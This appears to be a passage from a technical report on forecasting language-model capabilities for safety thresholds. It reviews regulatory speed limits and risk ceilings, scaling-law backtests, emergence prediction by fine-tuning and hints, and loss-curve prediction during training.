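Since the buffer depends so heavily on the doubling time, regulators could watch for acceleration. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a threshold that a company crosses when its models improve at five times the earlier rate for at least three months. This would detect a lasting acceleration, but possibly too late. With a seven-month doubling time, a buffer designed for nine months of growth allows ability to grow by a factor of 2.4. If the doubling time became five times shorter, ability would grow that much in under two months, before the three months were over.

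Regulators could instead limit the speed directly, which would let them set the doubling time rather than predict it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, analyse this idea mathematically. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. A company learns more by scaling the technology up, which it cannot undo, and by waiting, which postpones any benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about harm to others or more about the gains than the regulator does.

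The regulator first works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in control, given what it knows. It uses that path to cap the technology's scale and revises the cap as it learns. The company may go more slowly but never faster. If a company holds back despite being more eager to expand than society is, it must see value in waiting for news of possible dangers, and society benefits from that caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, whatever the company privately knows, society therefore does at least as well as if the regulator had made every decision, and no other rule has a better worst case.

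They also prove that the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to abandon. This is an advantage after a run of false alarms, when companies might expect a regulator to give way.

However, the guarantee depends on how accurate the regulator's beliefs are. A regulator that thinks a harmful technology is probably safe will set the cap too high. The model also has only one company, with a scale that the regulator can observe. In practice, training compute is the easiest quantity to cap, and a company could stay under that cap while improving its models through post-training and larger token budgets. In an example from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, models with a tenth of the training compute matched the scores of larger ones by using about ten times as many tokens.

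The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes capping the risk itself. Each company could incur at most, for example, a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. A company that stayed at this limit for a year would run a risk of about 11%, which is above the level at which Abaluck considers immediate action necessary.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a company could stay under a risk ceiling without falling more than a year behind schedule, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. The paper distinguishes the risk from each month spent with a capable model from the risk of each step to a stronger one. Slowing down prolongs exposure to the first and doesn't change the second, so a delay reduces risk only if safety researchers use the extra time well.

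Without further safety research, the final model in Gan's main scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Bringing it under the ceiling would take at least 17 months, even if the company devoted all its compute to that research. Under one policy that keeps both promises, the company first does only safety research, then repeats the original development schedule with a smaller share of its compute, which has grown much larger by then. This policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services.

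These percentages are only illustrative, because the inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements. In the calculation, no policy could keep both promises if safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is. A regulator who capped risk in this way would depend more on predicting how quickly researchers can make a dangerous ability safe than on predicting when it will arrive.

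## Backtests: predicting larger and newer models from existing ones

Researchers have tested capability forecasts mainly in two ways. A developer can train a series of small models with the recipe it plans to use for a large one, then extend the trend to the large model. The small models are easy to compare with each other, but training them is expensive. Researchers can also collect the scores of many public models from different developers and look for a pattern that newer models should follow. They don't have to pay to train these models, but the models differ in data and methods that developers often keep secret.

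### Small models trained by the same recipe

When OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, it also tried to predict something closer to an ability. It used HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short programs that a computer can check. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI fitted this formula to the small models:

−E_P[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

Here E_P is the average over a set of problems P, the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side approaches zero, so pass rates rise towards 100%. The logarithm makes an improvement from 1% to 2% count as much as one from 40% to 80%, so slow early progress on hard problems can influence the forecast.

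OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The small models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were close for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. Very low pass rates are hard to measure, and the formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is infinite when a small model never solves a problem. This is a serious gap for a safety gate, since the tasks that matter most may be those that small models cannot do. OpenAI also found that its earlier models got worse at a task called Hindsight Neglect as they grew, but GPT-4 did much better, so anyone extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

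*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends OpenAI's formula to the chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts, and adds a constant for failures that no amount of compute removes. A forecaster can choose the number of attempts that gives the most predictable trend, but the forecast then applies to a user who can try that many times.

Loss is still much easier to predict than pass rates. Marin, an open language-model project, registered a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters (adjustable weights) before training it. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast used 1/300 of the run's compute and came within 0.2% of the final loss. For a larger model with 129 billion parameters, Marin predicted a loss of 2.252, and Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the actual loss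 was lower. The forecast therefore underestimated the model, which for a gate is more dangerous than overestimating it.

The choice of formula affects even forecasts of loss. *Skaling* (2026) reports a test in which researchers fitted several formulas to low-compute training runs and used them to predict the loss of 112 high-compute runs. The best formula had an average error of 0.6%, and the widely used Chinchilla formula had an error about four times as large.

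### From compute to loss to a benchmark score

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's two-step method for predicting the benchmark scores of Llama 3 405B, its largest model that year, before training it.

Meta first trained small models with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters and selected the best size for each compute budget. It then measured how improbable each selected model found the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. This quantity, the negative log-likelihood N, is a form of loss, and it fell roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of compute rose:

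N = a − b log C

The second step converts N into accuracy through an S-shaped curve, which is flat for very weak models, steep in the middle, and flat again near the maximum score:

accuracy = y + hσ(c − dN), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The forecaster fits the constants a, b, c, d, y and h to the data. Meta put its planned compute into the first formula and the resulting N into the second. On ARC Challenge, which consists of multiple-choice grade-school science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low.

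The largest of the small models used about 1/3,800 of the final model's compute, so the extrapolation covered slightly less than the four orders of magnitude Meta describes. Meta also fitted the S-shaped curve partly to its older Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute than the small ones. A developer without strong earlier models would know less about the upper part of the curve.

A two-step forecast can go wrong at either step, and Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that the errors compound. The probability of the correct answer can also mislead, because a model may assign that answer a higher probability than before and still choose a wrong one whose probability has risen faster. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) therefore recommends tracking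 the probabilities of both correct and wrong answers.

Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, predicted accuracy directly from compute instead:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scored zero. They then fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the accuracy of larger ones on twelve benchmarks. In their comparison, this worked better than the two-step method.

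### How large the errors are

These backtests extrapolate over very different distances, so their errors are hard to compare. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) is a useful reference point because it tests predictions of both average scores across many tasks and scores on single tasks over the same distance, a tenfold increase in compute. Owen fitted S-shaped curves to public models' scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of its more difficult ones.

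| Backtest | Predicted quantity | Increase in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | Final loss | 300 times | Within 0.2% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | ARC Challenge accuracy | About 3,800 times | Slightly too low |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Accuracy on 12 benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average, 5.6 on the worst benchmark |
| Owen | Average score on BIG-Bench Hard | 10 times | 6 points on average |
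| Owen | Scores on individual BIG-Bench tasks | 10 times | 18 points on average |

Suppose a developer has set a capability threshold at a score of 60% and forecasts that its next model will score 40%. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 6 points, the model has about a 0.4% chance of reaching the threshold. If the average error is 18 points, the chance is about 19%. A developer that delays whenever the chance exceeds 1% could go ahead in the first case but would have to wait in the second. With 18-point errors, it could go ahead only if the predicted score were about 8% or less, roughly 52 points below the threshold.

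A model's average score across tasks is easier to predict than its score on a single task, because errors on separate tasks partly cancel. But a gate usually concerns one ability, and a model may cross the gate's threshold for that ability while its average score rises as expected.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, used results from earlier experiments on 46 tasks to check how often scores on individual tasks follow a regular trend, meaning a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) did. On the others, scores fell as models improved, alternately rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear trend, or showed no trend.

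The same task could also follow a regular trend in one study but not in another. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, had a clean trend in one set of experiments but not in another that used fewer answer choices and a different model design. In some comparisons, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text changed which training data appeared better.

The 39% figure may understate how many tasks can be forecast. Lourie and colleagues counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, although a forecaster might predict it with an S-shaped formula. They also found that one task appeared to have no trend because the models in one study were too similar. Krajewski and colleagues had better results partly because they used one training recipe and a selection of popular benchmarks. Still, a developer has to show that a particular task scales regularly before relying on a forecast of it,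 which requires models that can already perform the task to some extent.

### Observational scaling laws

Few outsiders can afford to train a series of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used 77 public models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes.

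They began with scores on eight ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one usually do well on others, so a few general factors can summarise most of the results. Ruan and colleagues found these factors by principal component analysis, a statistical method that looks for the combinations of scores along which models differ most:

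B_im ≈ γ_i · S_m

B_im is the result of model m on benchmark i, S_m is a short list of the model's factor scores, and γ_i gives the weight of each factor on that benchmark. The first factor, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models. Adding two more factors, which mostly reflected reasoning and programming, raised this to about 97%.

Ruan and colleagues then related the factors to compute within each family f:

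S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

The constants θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently a family turns compute into ability, so two families can reach different levels with the same compute. Within a family, the first factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

Finally, they predicted accuracy Y on a new, more complex task from the factors:

Y_m ≈ σ(β · S_m + α)

The weights β and the constant α apply to all families, so researchers can fit them to dozens of models rather than the three to five in a typical family. With so many points, a jump that looks abrupt in one family can turn out to be a steep but smooth curve.

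For the main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the performance of 30 stronger ones. The tasks included some that other researchers had called emergent because performance had seemed to stay at chance until models reached a certain size. The factors predicted the rise on these tasks much better than compute did. In May 2024 they also published their formulas in advance, and by September the predictions had held up well on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

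They also used models no better than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict GPT-4's overall scores on two collections of AI agent tasks. This is encouraging, but the test set contained only GPT-4 for one collection and only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for the other.

Ruan and colleagues calculated GPT-4's factors from its own scores on ordinary benchmarks, so their method predicted performance on a difficult test from performance on easy ones after the model existed. That could help a developer decide whether a finished model needs a slow or dangerous test. To decide whether to train a model, the developer would first have to predict its factors from compute, which adds another source of error and requires data from the same model family.

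A developer worried about misuse also needs to know how much anyone could get out of a model, rather than how well models of that size usually do. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this upper limit from thousands of models that developers had already post-trained. For each level of pretraining compute, they fitted a curve intended to lie above 98% of the scores:

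q(C) = y + hσ(a + b log C)

They then checked whether models from the next few months stayed below the limit. On four of six benchmarks, the share that stayed below was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On a difficult mathematics benchmark, newer models exceeded the limit more often because post-training was improving. The base models were already close to the limit on a test of knowledge but far below it in mathematics.

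An error of two percentage points could mean that 4% of models exceed the limit instead of 2%, which doubles the number of surprises. Zhang and colleagues also compared older and newer models only where their compute overlapped. Their results support using such a limit for models of familiar size over a few months, but do not show how well it would work for a much larger training run.

### Forecasting agents by release date

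Companies often keep the compute of their best models secret, so some forecasters use release dates instead. Researchers did this for AI agents in early 2025, using Elo ratings as an intermediate measure of ability. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The method first predicts the rating R that the best models will have at time t, then converts it into a benchmark score:

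R(t) = a + bt

score = σ(c + dR)

The researchers tested six methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard. The most accurate method predicted Ruan and colleagues' first factor from a model's release date, then predicted the benchmark score from that factor. A version that used Elo ratings instead of the factor was nearly as accurate.

They then tested 17 models with simple agent software and forecast scores for early 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs. They predicted 55% for agents with little elicitation and 85% for agents with much more.

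Anthropic reported a score of about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The benchmark's maintainers used a deliberately simple agent program and measured about 74% for the same model. The high forecast was about 4 points too high, which is good for a prediction made a year ahead, while the low forecast was about 19 points too low.

The researchers had expected elicitation to make a 30-point difference, but in this comparison it made only a 7-point difference. This fits METR's earlier finding that outside software adds little once a developer has trained a model well. A company that tested its model with simple software and trusted the low forecast would have had far less time to prepare than it thought.

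A forecast by date describes what the best models anywhere will probably do, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether a particular training run will reach a threshold. It is more useful for planning safeguards that take years to build.

### Composite capability indices

Benchmarks become useless for long-term forecasting once the best models solve nearly everything in them. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind the index. It estimates an ability A_m for each model and a difficulty D_b for each benchmark from the formula

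score = σ(s_b(A_m − D_b))

where s_b describes how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because benchmarks share some models, the method can compare two models that never took the same test.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The best models' ability had risen by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending that trend to October 2028 gave about 4.4 units, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert an index value into expected scores on individual benchmarks.

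To test the method, Ho and colleagues made a forecast using only data from before September 2024. The forecast slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They deliberately chose a difficult date, just before developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

A small error in the assumed rate of progress can add up to a large one over a three-year forecast. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change, they found that it rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. If a forecaster assumed the slower rate for three years while models improved at the faster one, the forecast would be off by about one unit, which is almost the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

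The index could instead serve as an early warning that progress has accelerated. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But when the rate had not changed, they falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, which seems right given the false alarm rate.

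A single number also hides differences between abilities. Claude models did better than their index values implied at programming, but worse at a test that required interpreting images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* proposes four scales instead, partly because most people solve abstract visual puzzles easily and do badly on specialist science questions, while many models do the opposite. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that the 2024 acceleration may not have extended to tasks whose answers are hard to check. A developer concerned with one dangerous ability would need to know how closely that ability follows the index.

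### Scores above chance and a stable recipe

All these methods need some models that already perform better than chance. OpenAI excluded the problems its small models could hardly solve. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above random guessing. Ruan and colleagues could predict performance on emergent tasks from weak models, but some of those models had already begun to improve on the tasks.

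Scores at the lower end of an S-shaped curve give little information about where the steep part begins. Suppose one model scores 1% on a task and another, with ten times the compute, scores 2%. If random guessing would score zero, an S-shaped curve through these two points reaches 50% after a further 340,000-fold increase in compute. If the second model scored 3% instead, the required increase would be only about 1,300-fold. A difference of one percentage point, which could easily be chance on a small test, changes the forecast from an amount of compute no developer could afford to one that a developer might reach within years.

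The methods also assume that developers will keep training models in much the same way. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability has been falling about sixfold each year, although their estimates for different model families range from no change to a fiftyfold fall. At the sixfold rate, a run two years from now would do as well as one with 36 times as much compute today. That is a bigger change than the tenfold steps over which Owen measured errors of 6 and 18 points.

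Post-training makes the assumption of a stable training recipe harder to satisfy than it was for GPT-4. In 2023 OpenAI found that post-training had little effect on GPT-4's exam results, so a forecast based on pretraining covered most of what those exams measured. Reinforcement learning now accounts for much more of a model's ability in mathematics and programming, so a developer would need small-scale experiments that include it. Even with a stable recipe, forecasters cannot extrapolate an ability until some model shows it, so researchers have tried using fine-tuning to bring it out earlier.

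## Fine-tuning weak models to predict when an ability will appear

Every existing model may score no better than chance on tests of a dangerous new ability. If models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute all score 25% on a four-choice test, both a flat line and a curve that rises sharply at 200 units fit the results. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

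Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning weak models on examples of a task made the ability appear in models that otherwise scored at chance. With more examples, it appeared in even weaker models.

### The emergence law

Testers usually give a base model a few-shot prompt, which contains a handful of solved examples and leaves the weights unchanged. Snell and colleagues treat this as the limiting case of fine-tuning on very little data. They measure how the onset of an ability moves as they reduce the fine-tuning data, then extend the trend down to the few examples in a prompt. Two formulas describe this:

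performance = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

L is the model's pretraining loss in nats, units based on natural logarithms. D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the loss at which the ability appears after fine-tuning on that many. A model's score stays at the floor B, which is roughly chance, until its loss falls below E(D), and then rises in a straight line with slope A. The constants k, α and C describe how E(D) changes with D. More data raises E(D), so a weaker model, which has a higher loss, can show the ability. Snell and colleagues call the second formula an emergence law.

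The study used loss rather than size to measure a model's strength because models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, both before and after fine-tuning. A forecaster can therefore use checkpoints from one training run instead of training a series of models.

Snell and colleagues tested the procedure on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They used six checkpoints of OpenLLaMA 3B, a public model with 3 billion parameters, saved at points between 42 billion and 1 trillion tokens of training. All six scored near chance when prompted with five examples. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the full set of training questions and on two random samples at each of six smaller sizes, for 78 runs in total. They then fitted both formulas to all the scores at once, giving more weight to the runs with little data because these are closest to prompting.

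Finally, they set D to 5, the number of examples in the prompt, which gave a predicted onset at a loss of 1.855. A model with a loss of 1.90 should therefore still score at chance, and one with a loss of 1.80 should score slightly above it. The true onset, measured with larger OpenLLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, was 1.814.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Snell and colleagues repeated the test on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). The table shows their forecasts from the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. The last column gives the largest increase in compute over which a forecast succeeded when they left out the later checkpoints.

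| Task | Predicted onset (loss) | 90% interval | Actual onset (loss) | Compute lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |

All four predictions met the success criterion of falling within 0.1 nats of the actual onset. But two of the four onsets lay outside their 90% intervals, and if the intervals were well calibrated, two or more misses in four would happen only about 5% of the time. On CoLA, the ability appeared in a weaker model than the interval covered, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a gate.

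A tolerance of 0.1 nats is also fairly wide. In the Llama 2 family, whose losses Snell and colleagues list, the models with 13 and 34 billion parameters differ in loss by that amount. Meta trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 2.6 times as much compute.

The method could also fail without warning. When Snell and colleagues left out only the last checkpoint on CommonsenseQA, the error rose from 0.003 to 0.985 nats, and the uncertainty interval was far from the true value. The error on CommonsenseQA also varied with the choice of fine-tuning examples, from 0.035 nats with one set of random samples to 1.557 with another. On GSM8K, a forecast from an early set of checkpoints succeeded, but adding the next checkpoint raised the error just above the limit for a successful forecast. A developer making a real forecast could not check it against larger models, so it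 would struggle to tell a good fit from a bad one.

Two further experiments are more encouraging. A second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different data, acquired the MMLU ability earlier than the first, and the method correctly predicted this order from the small models. Snell and colleagues also tried APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16%. Fine-tuning moved the onset here too. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has tested this prediction, because doing so would require a larger model trained on the same data as Llama 2.

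### What a fourfold lead means in months

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about 10 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval is four- to sixfold growth per year, which gives a range of 9 to 12 months. The smaller leads on CommonsenseQA and CoLA would be about five and six months, respectively.

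Ten months is enough to improve misuse classifiers, and perhaps to reach the highest security level if the groundwork exists, but urgent measures to protect weights may take a year. The fine-tuning experiments would also take up some of the ten months. Better algorithms could shorten the lead further, because they let developers reach a given loss with less compute. If they added a sixfold gain each year, which is Ho and colleagues' estimate for reaching a given ability, the fourfold lead would last only about five months.

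On the other hand, the law predicts when scores first rise above chance, and a capability threshold will usually be well above that. This gives the developer extra time, but the law does not reliably predict how much, because Snell and colleagues chose a straight line to locate the point where scores start to rise and did not try to predict scores beyond it.

"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" acknowledges that its fourfold lead in training compute is far short of the thousandfold lead OpenAI achieved on programming problems that its small models could sometimes solve, and that high-stakes decisions may require a lead closer to OpenAI's. The method is most useful as a signal to start preparing. It has not been reliable enough for a developer to treat a prediction that an ability won't appear yet as permission to train.

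### Detecting very rare successes

A model may score zero on a test only because it was given too few attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PassUntil, a method that lets a model keep trying a problem until it reaches a fixed number of successes, r, usually one or two. The estimated success rate is r/K, where K is the number of attempts made. With up to 100,000 attempts per problem, the method can detect success rates of around one in 100,000.

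These tiny rates often improved steadily with model size N, following the formula

success rate ≈ exp(−cN^(−α))

where c and α are positive constants. This has the same shape as the formula OpenAI used for GPT-4's programming scores. Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of one with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. On a task of guessing films from emojis, they predicted 0.31% and the model achieved 0.26%.

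The HumanEval result is very close, but the model being predicted used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model used in the fit. PassUntil also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide small improvements.

Some abilities also improved faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues examined eight tasks in which a model must learn an unusual pattern from examples. On five, improvement sped up as models grew. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. They suggest that a model may contain several internal mechanisms for the same task. A mechanism that contributes almost nothing in small models can improve faster than the others and eventually contribute the most, so a curve fitted to the small models would underestimate the large ones. This explanation fits their data, but they did not look for the mechanisms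 inside the models.

### Does emergence depend on the metric?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that sudden jumps in ability come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score jumps from 0.1% to 3% to 35%.

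"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. On arithmetic problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on long answers rose abruptly with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test problems, even the smallest models were better than chance. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the scoring used the probabilities the models gave to the answers.

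Snell and colleagues reply that the all-or-nothing score is often what people care about. An exploit that is 90% correct may not work at all. They also found jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they used a continuous score, the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

Later work supports both sides. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) derives the typical sudden rise from smooth improvements in how highly a model ranks the correct token. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measurements at once, including word length and vocabulary. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a clear example of a real jump, though on an artificial retrieval task. A model with too few layers for a given difficulty cannot solve the task,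 however researchers score its answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a strong case that many published jumps came from how the tasks were scored, but that doesn't make the jumps harmless or easy to forecast. A developer who sees token probabilities improve smoothly still has to work out when the model will start completing whole tasks correctly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that extrapolating task performance remains difficult even with carefully constructed metrics. Even so, weak models often contain a measurable signal of an ability before it appears, which is also why PassUntil works.

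### Giving weak models hints

No published study appears to have replicated the emergence law on newer or larger models. The closest extension is from November 2026. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make a task easier by giving the model help rather than training. They show it the beginning of a correct solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger "teacher" model influence each token it writes. They then fit one formula to results at many levels of help:

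accuracy = max(F, m + (M − m)σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is the S-shaped function from the earlier backtests. F is the score of models that have not yet acquired the ability, m and M are the curve's lower and upper limits, and the β constants describe how compute and help affect the score. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original task.

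Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with Delphi, the Marin project's series of models. Without help, the models scored close to zero until they had used about 10^22 calculations in training. Using the teacher method and only models trained with up to 10^20 calculations, the researchers predicted the 25.9% score of a model trained with 10^23 to within 3 percentage points. The prediction from a standard scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low.

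This is a thousandfold extrapolation, equivalent to more than four years of growth in frontier compute. If the method worked as well for dangerous abilities, it would give enough notice even for some of the slowest safeguards. But the test was a backtest on one familiar benchmark, with models that all followed the same recipe. The average error over nine sets of small models was 3.3 points, but it rose to 10.2 when the researchers used only the original Delphi models, most of which had one training run at each level of compute. Repeating training runs is affordable for small models but not for frontier ones.

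A frontier developer may also have no stronger model to use as the teacher. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried a teacher from the same model family and showed it the solution, but the forecasts were poor. The two methods that need no teacher had large errors on Delphi when extrapolating by more than a factor of ten. One method's forecasts were too high and the other's were too low, though their average was more accurate.

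### Applying these methods to dangerous abilities

Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these methods on a dangerous ability. Snell and colleagues often needed only a few hundred examples to see an ability begin to appear. Collecting that many is feasible for hacking, because many exercises have known solutions. For biological weapons, a developer would have to collect successful instructions and train a model on them, which would create the kind of model the gate is supposed to prevent. The developer could use a harmless laboratory task instead, but would have to show that the two abilities appear at about the same time. Giving a model hints avoids training a dangerous one but still requires correct solutions. PassUntil requires only a way to check answers, but in biology that may involve laboratory work.

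The fine-tuning results matter more than the forecast when the threat is someone stealing or downloading the weights. The emergence law predicts when a model will show an ability from a prompt alone, but anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model. If a few hundred examples are enough to bring out the ability, a developer should treat it as already present when deciding how to protect the weights or whether to publish them.

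Long agent tasks are harder for all three methods. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective when a task combines many skills. PassUntil would quickly become too expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt at one of AISI's simulated network attacks costs about $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, getting one success at $3,000 an attempt would cost about $300 million on average.

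Hints may be more practical here, because testers can carry out the first part of a successful attack and let the model finish it. Van Adrichem and colleagues propose this but have not tried it. They cite a 2026 study by Yu and colleagues that used the beginnings of successful agent runs to rank base models that could hardly solve any tasks alone. Such a ranking can help a developer choose between models, but gating also requires predicting when a model will succeed unaided.

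Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because the emergence law measures a model's strength by its pretraining loss, which leaves out gains from later training. A law fitted to base models could therefore predict the onset much too late. Snell and colleagues tested models that differed mainly in size and amount of pretraining data, and they caution that the law may not transfer to models trained in other ways.

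Hints have at least worked on finished models. Van Adrichem and colleagues used the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to predict how the 32-billion-parameter version would score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. It scored 12%. Their forecast was off by 3 percentage points, while an ordinary curve predicted nearly 100%. But the models all came from one generation, and the forecast used size as its only measure of their strength.

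## Predicting the end of a training run from its early part

Once a training run has begun, a developer can measure the model itself instead of relying only on other models. The developer sees the loss after every step and can test each checkpoint, but still has to predict the loss at the end of pretraining, what abilities the model will have at that loss, and how much reinforcement learning will add.

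### From the loss so far to the final loss

Simply extending the early loss curve gives a poor prediction of the final loss because developers change the learning rate during the run. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the model's weights. Developers usually raise it quickly at the start and then lower it on a planned schedule. Large steps make fast progress but overshoot, which keeps the loss higher than necessary, so the loss falls further when the learning rate comes down.

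A checkpoint from the middle of a run therefore looks weaker than it is. Anyone who had it could improve it with little extra compute by training it further at a lower learning rate. To assess the checkpoint fairly, a developer can do this to a copy and test the copy.

Developers can also correct for the schedule mathematically. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, use the formula

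L(t) = L₀ + A · S(t)^(−α) − D(t)

L(t) is the loss at step t, S(t) is the sum of the learning rates up to that step, and D(t) is the extra fall in loss from lowering the learning rate. L₀, A and α are constants. After fitting the full formula to at most three runs, Luo and colleagues accurately predicted loss curves under schedules they had not used in the fit.

Small models can also show what shape a large model's curve will have. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained models with about 10 to 80 million parameters on images and chess games. Larger models trained for longer and reached a lower loss, so the original curves looked different. Qiu and colleagues then rescaled them:

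ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀)

L(x) is the loss after a fraction x of the run, L(1) is the final loss, and L₀ is the estimated loss that no amount of compute can remove. After rescaling, the curves for all model sizes fell on a single curve. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of the run, the curves for different model sizes differed less, for much of the run, than the curves from repeated runs of a single model.

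Scaling laws partly explain the collapse. If the removable loss has one part that shrinks with more data and another that shrinks with a larger model, a developer who divides compute efficiently between data and size keeps the two parts in a constant ratio as models grow. Dividing by the final removable loss then cancels the effect of size. The collapse fails if the developer scales the learning rate or the amount of data badly.

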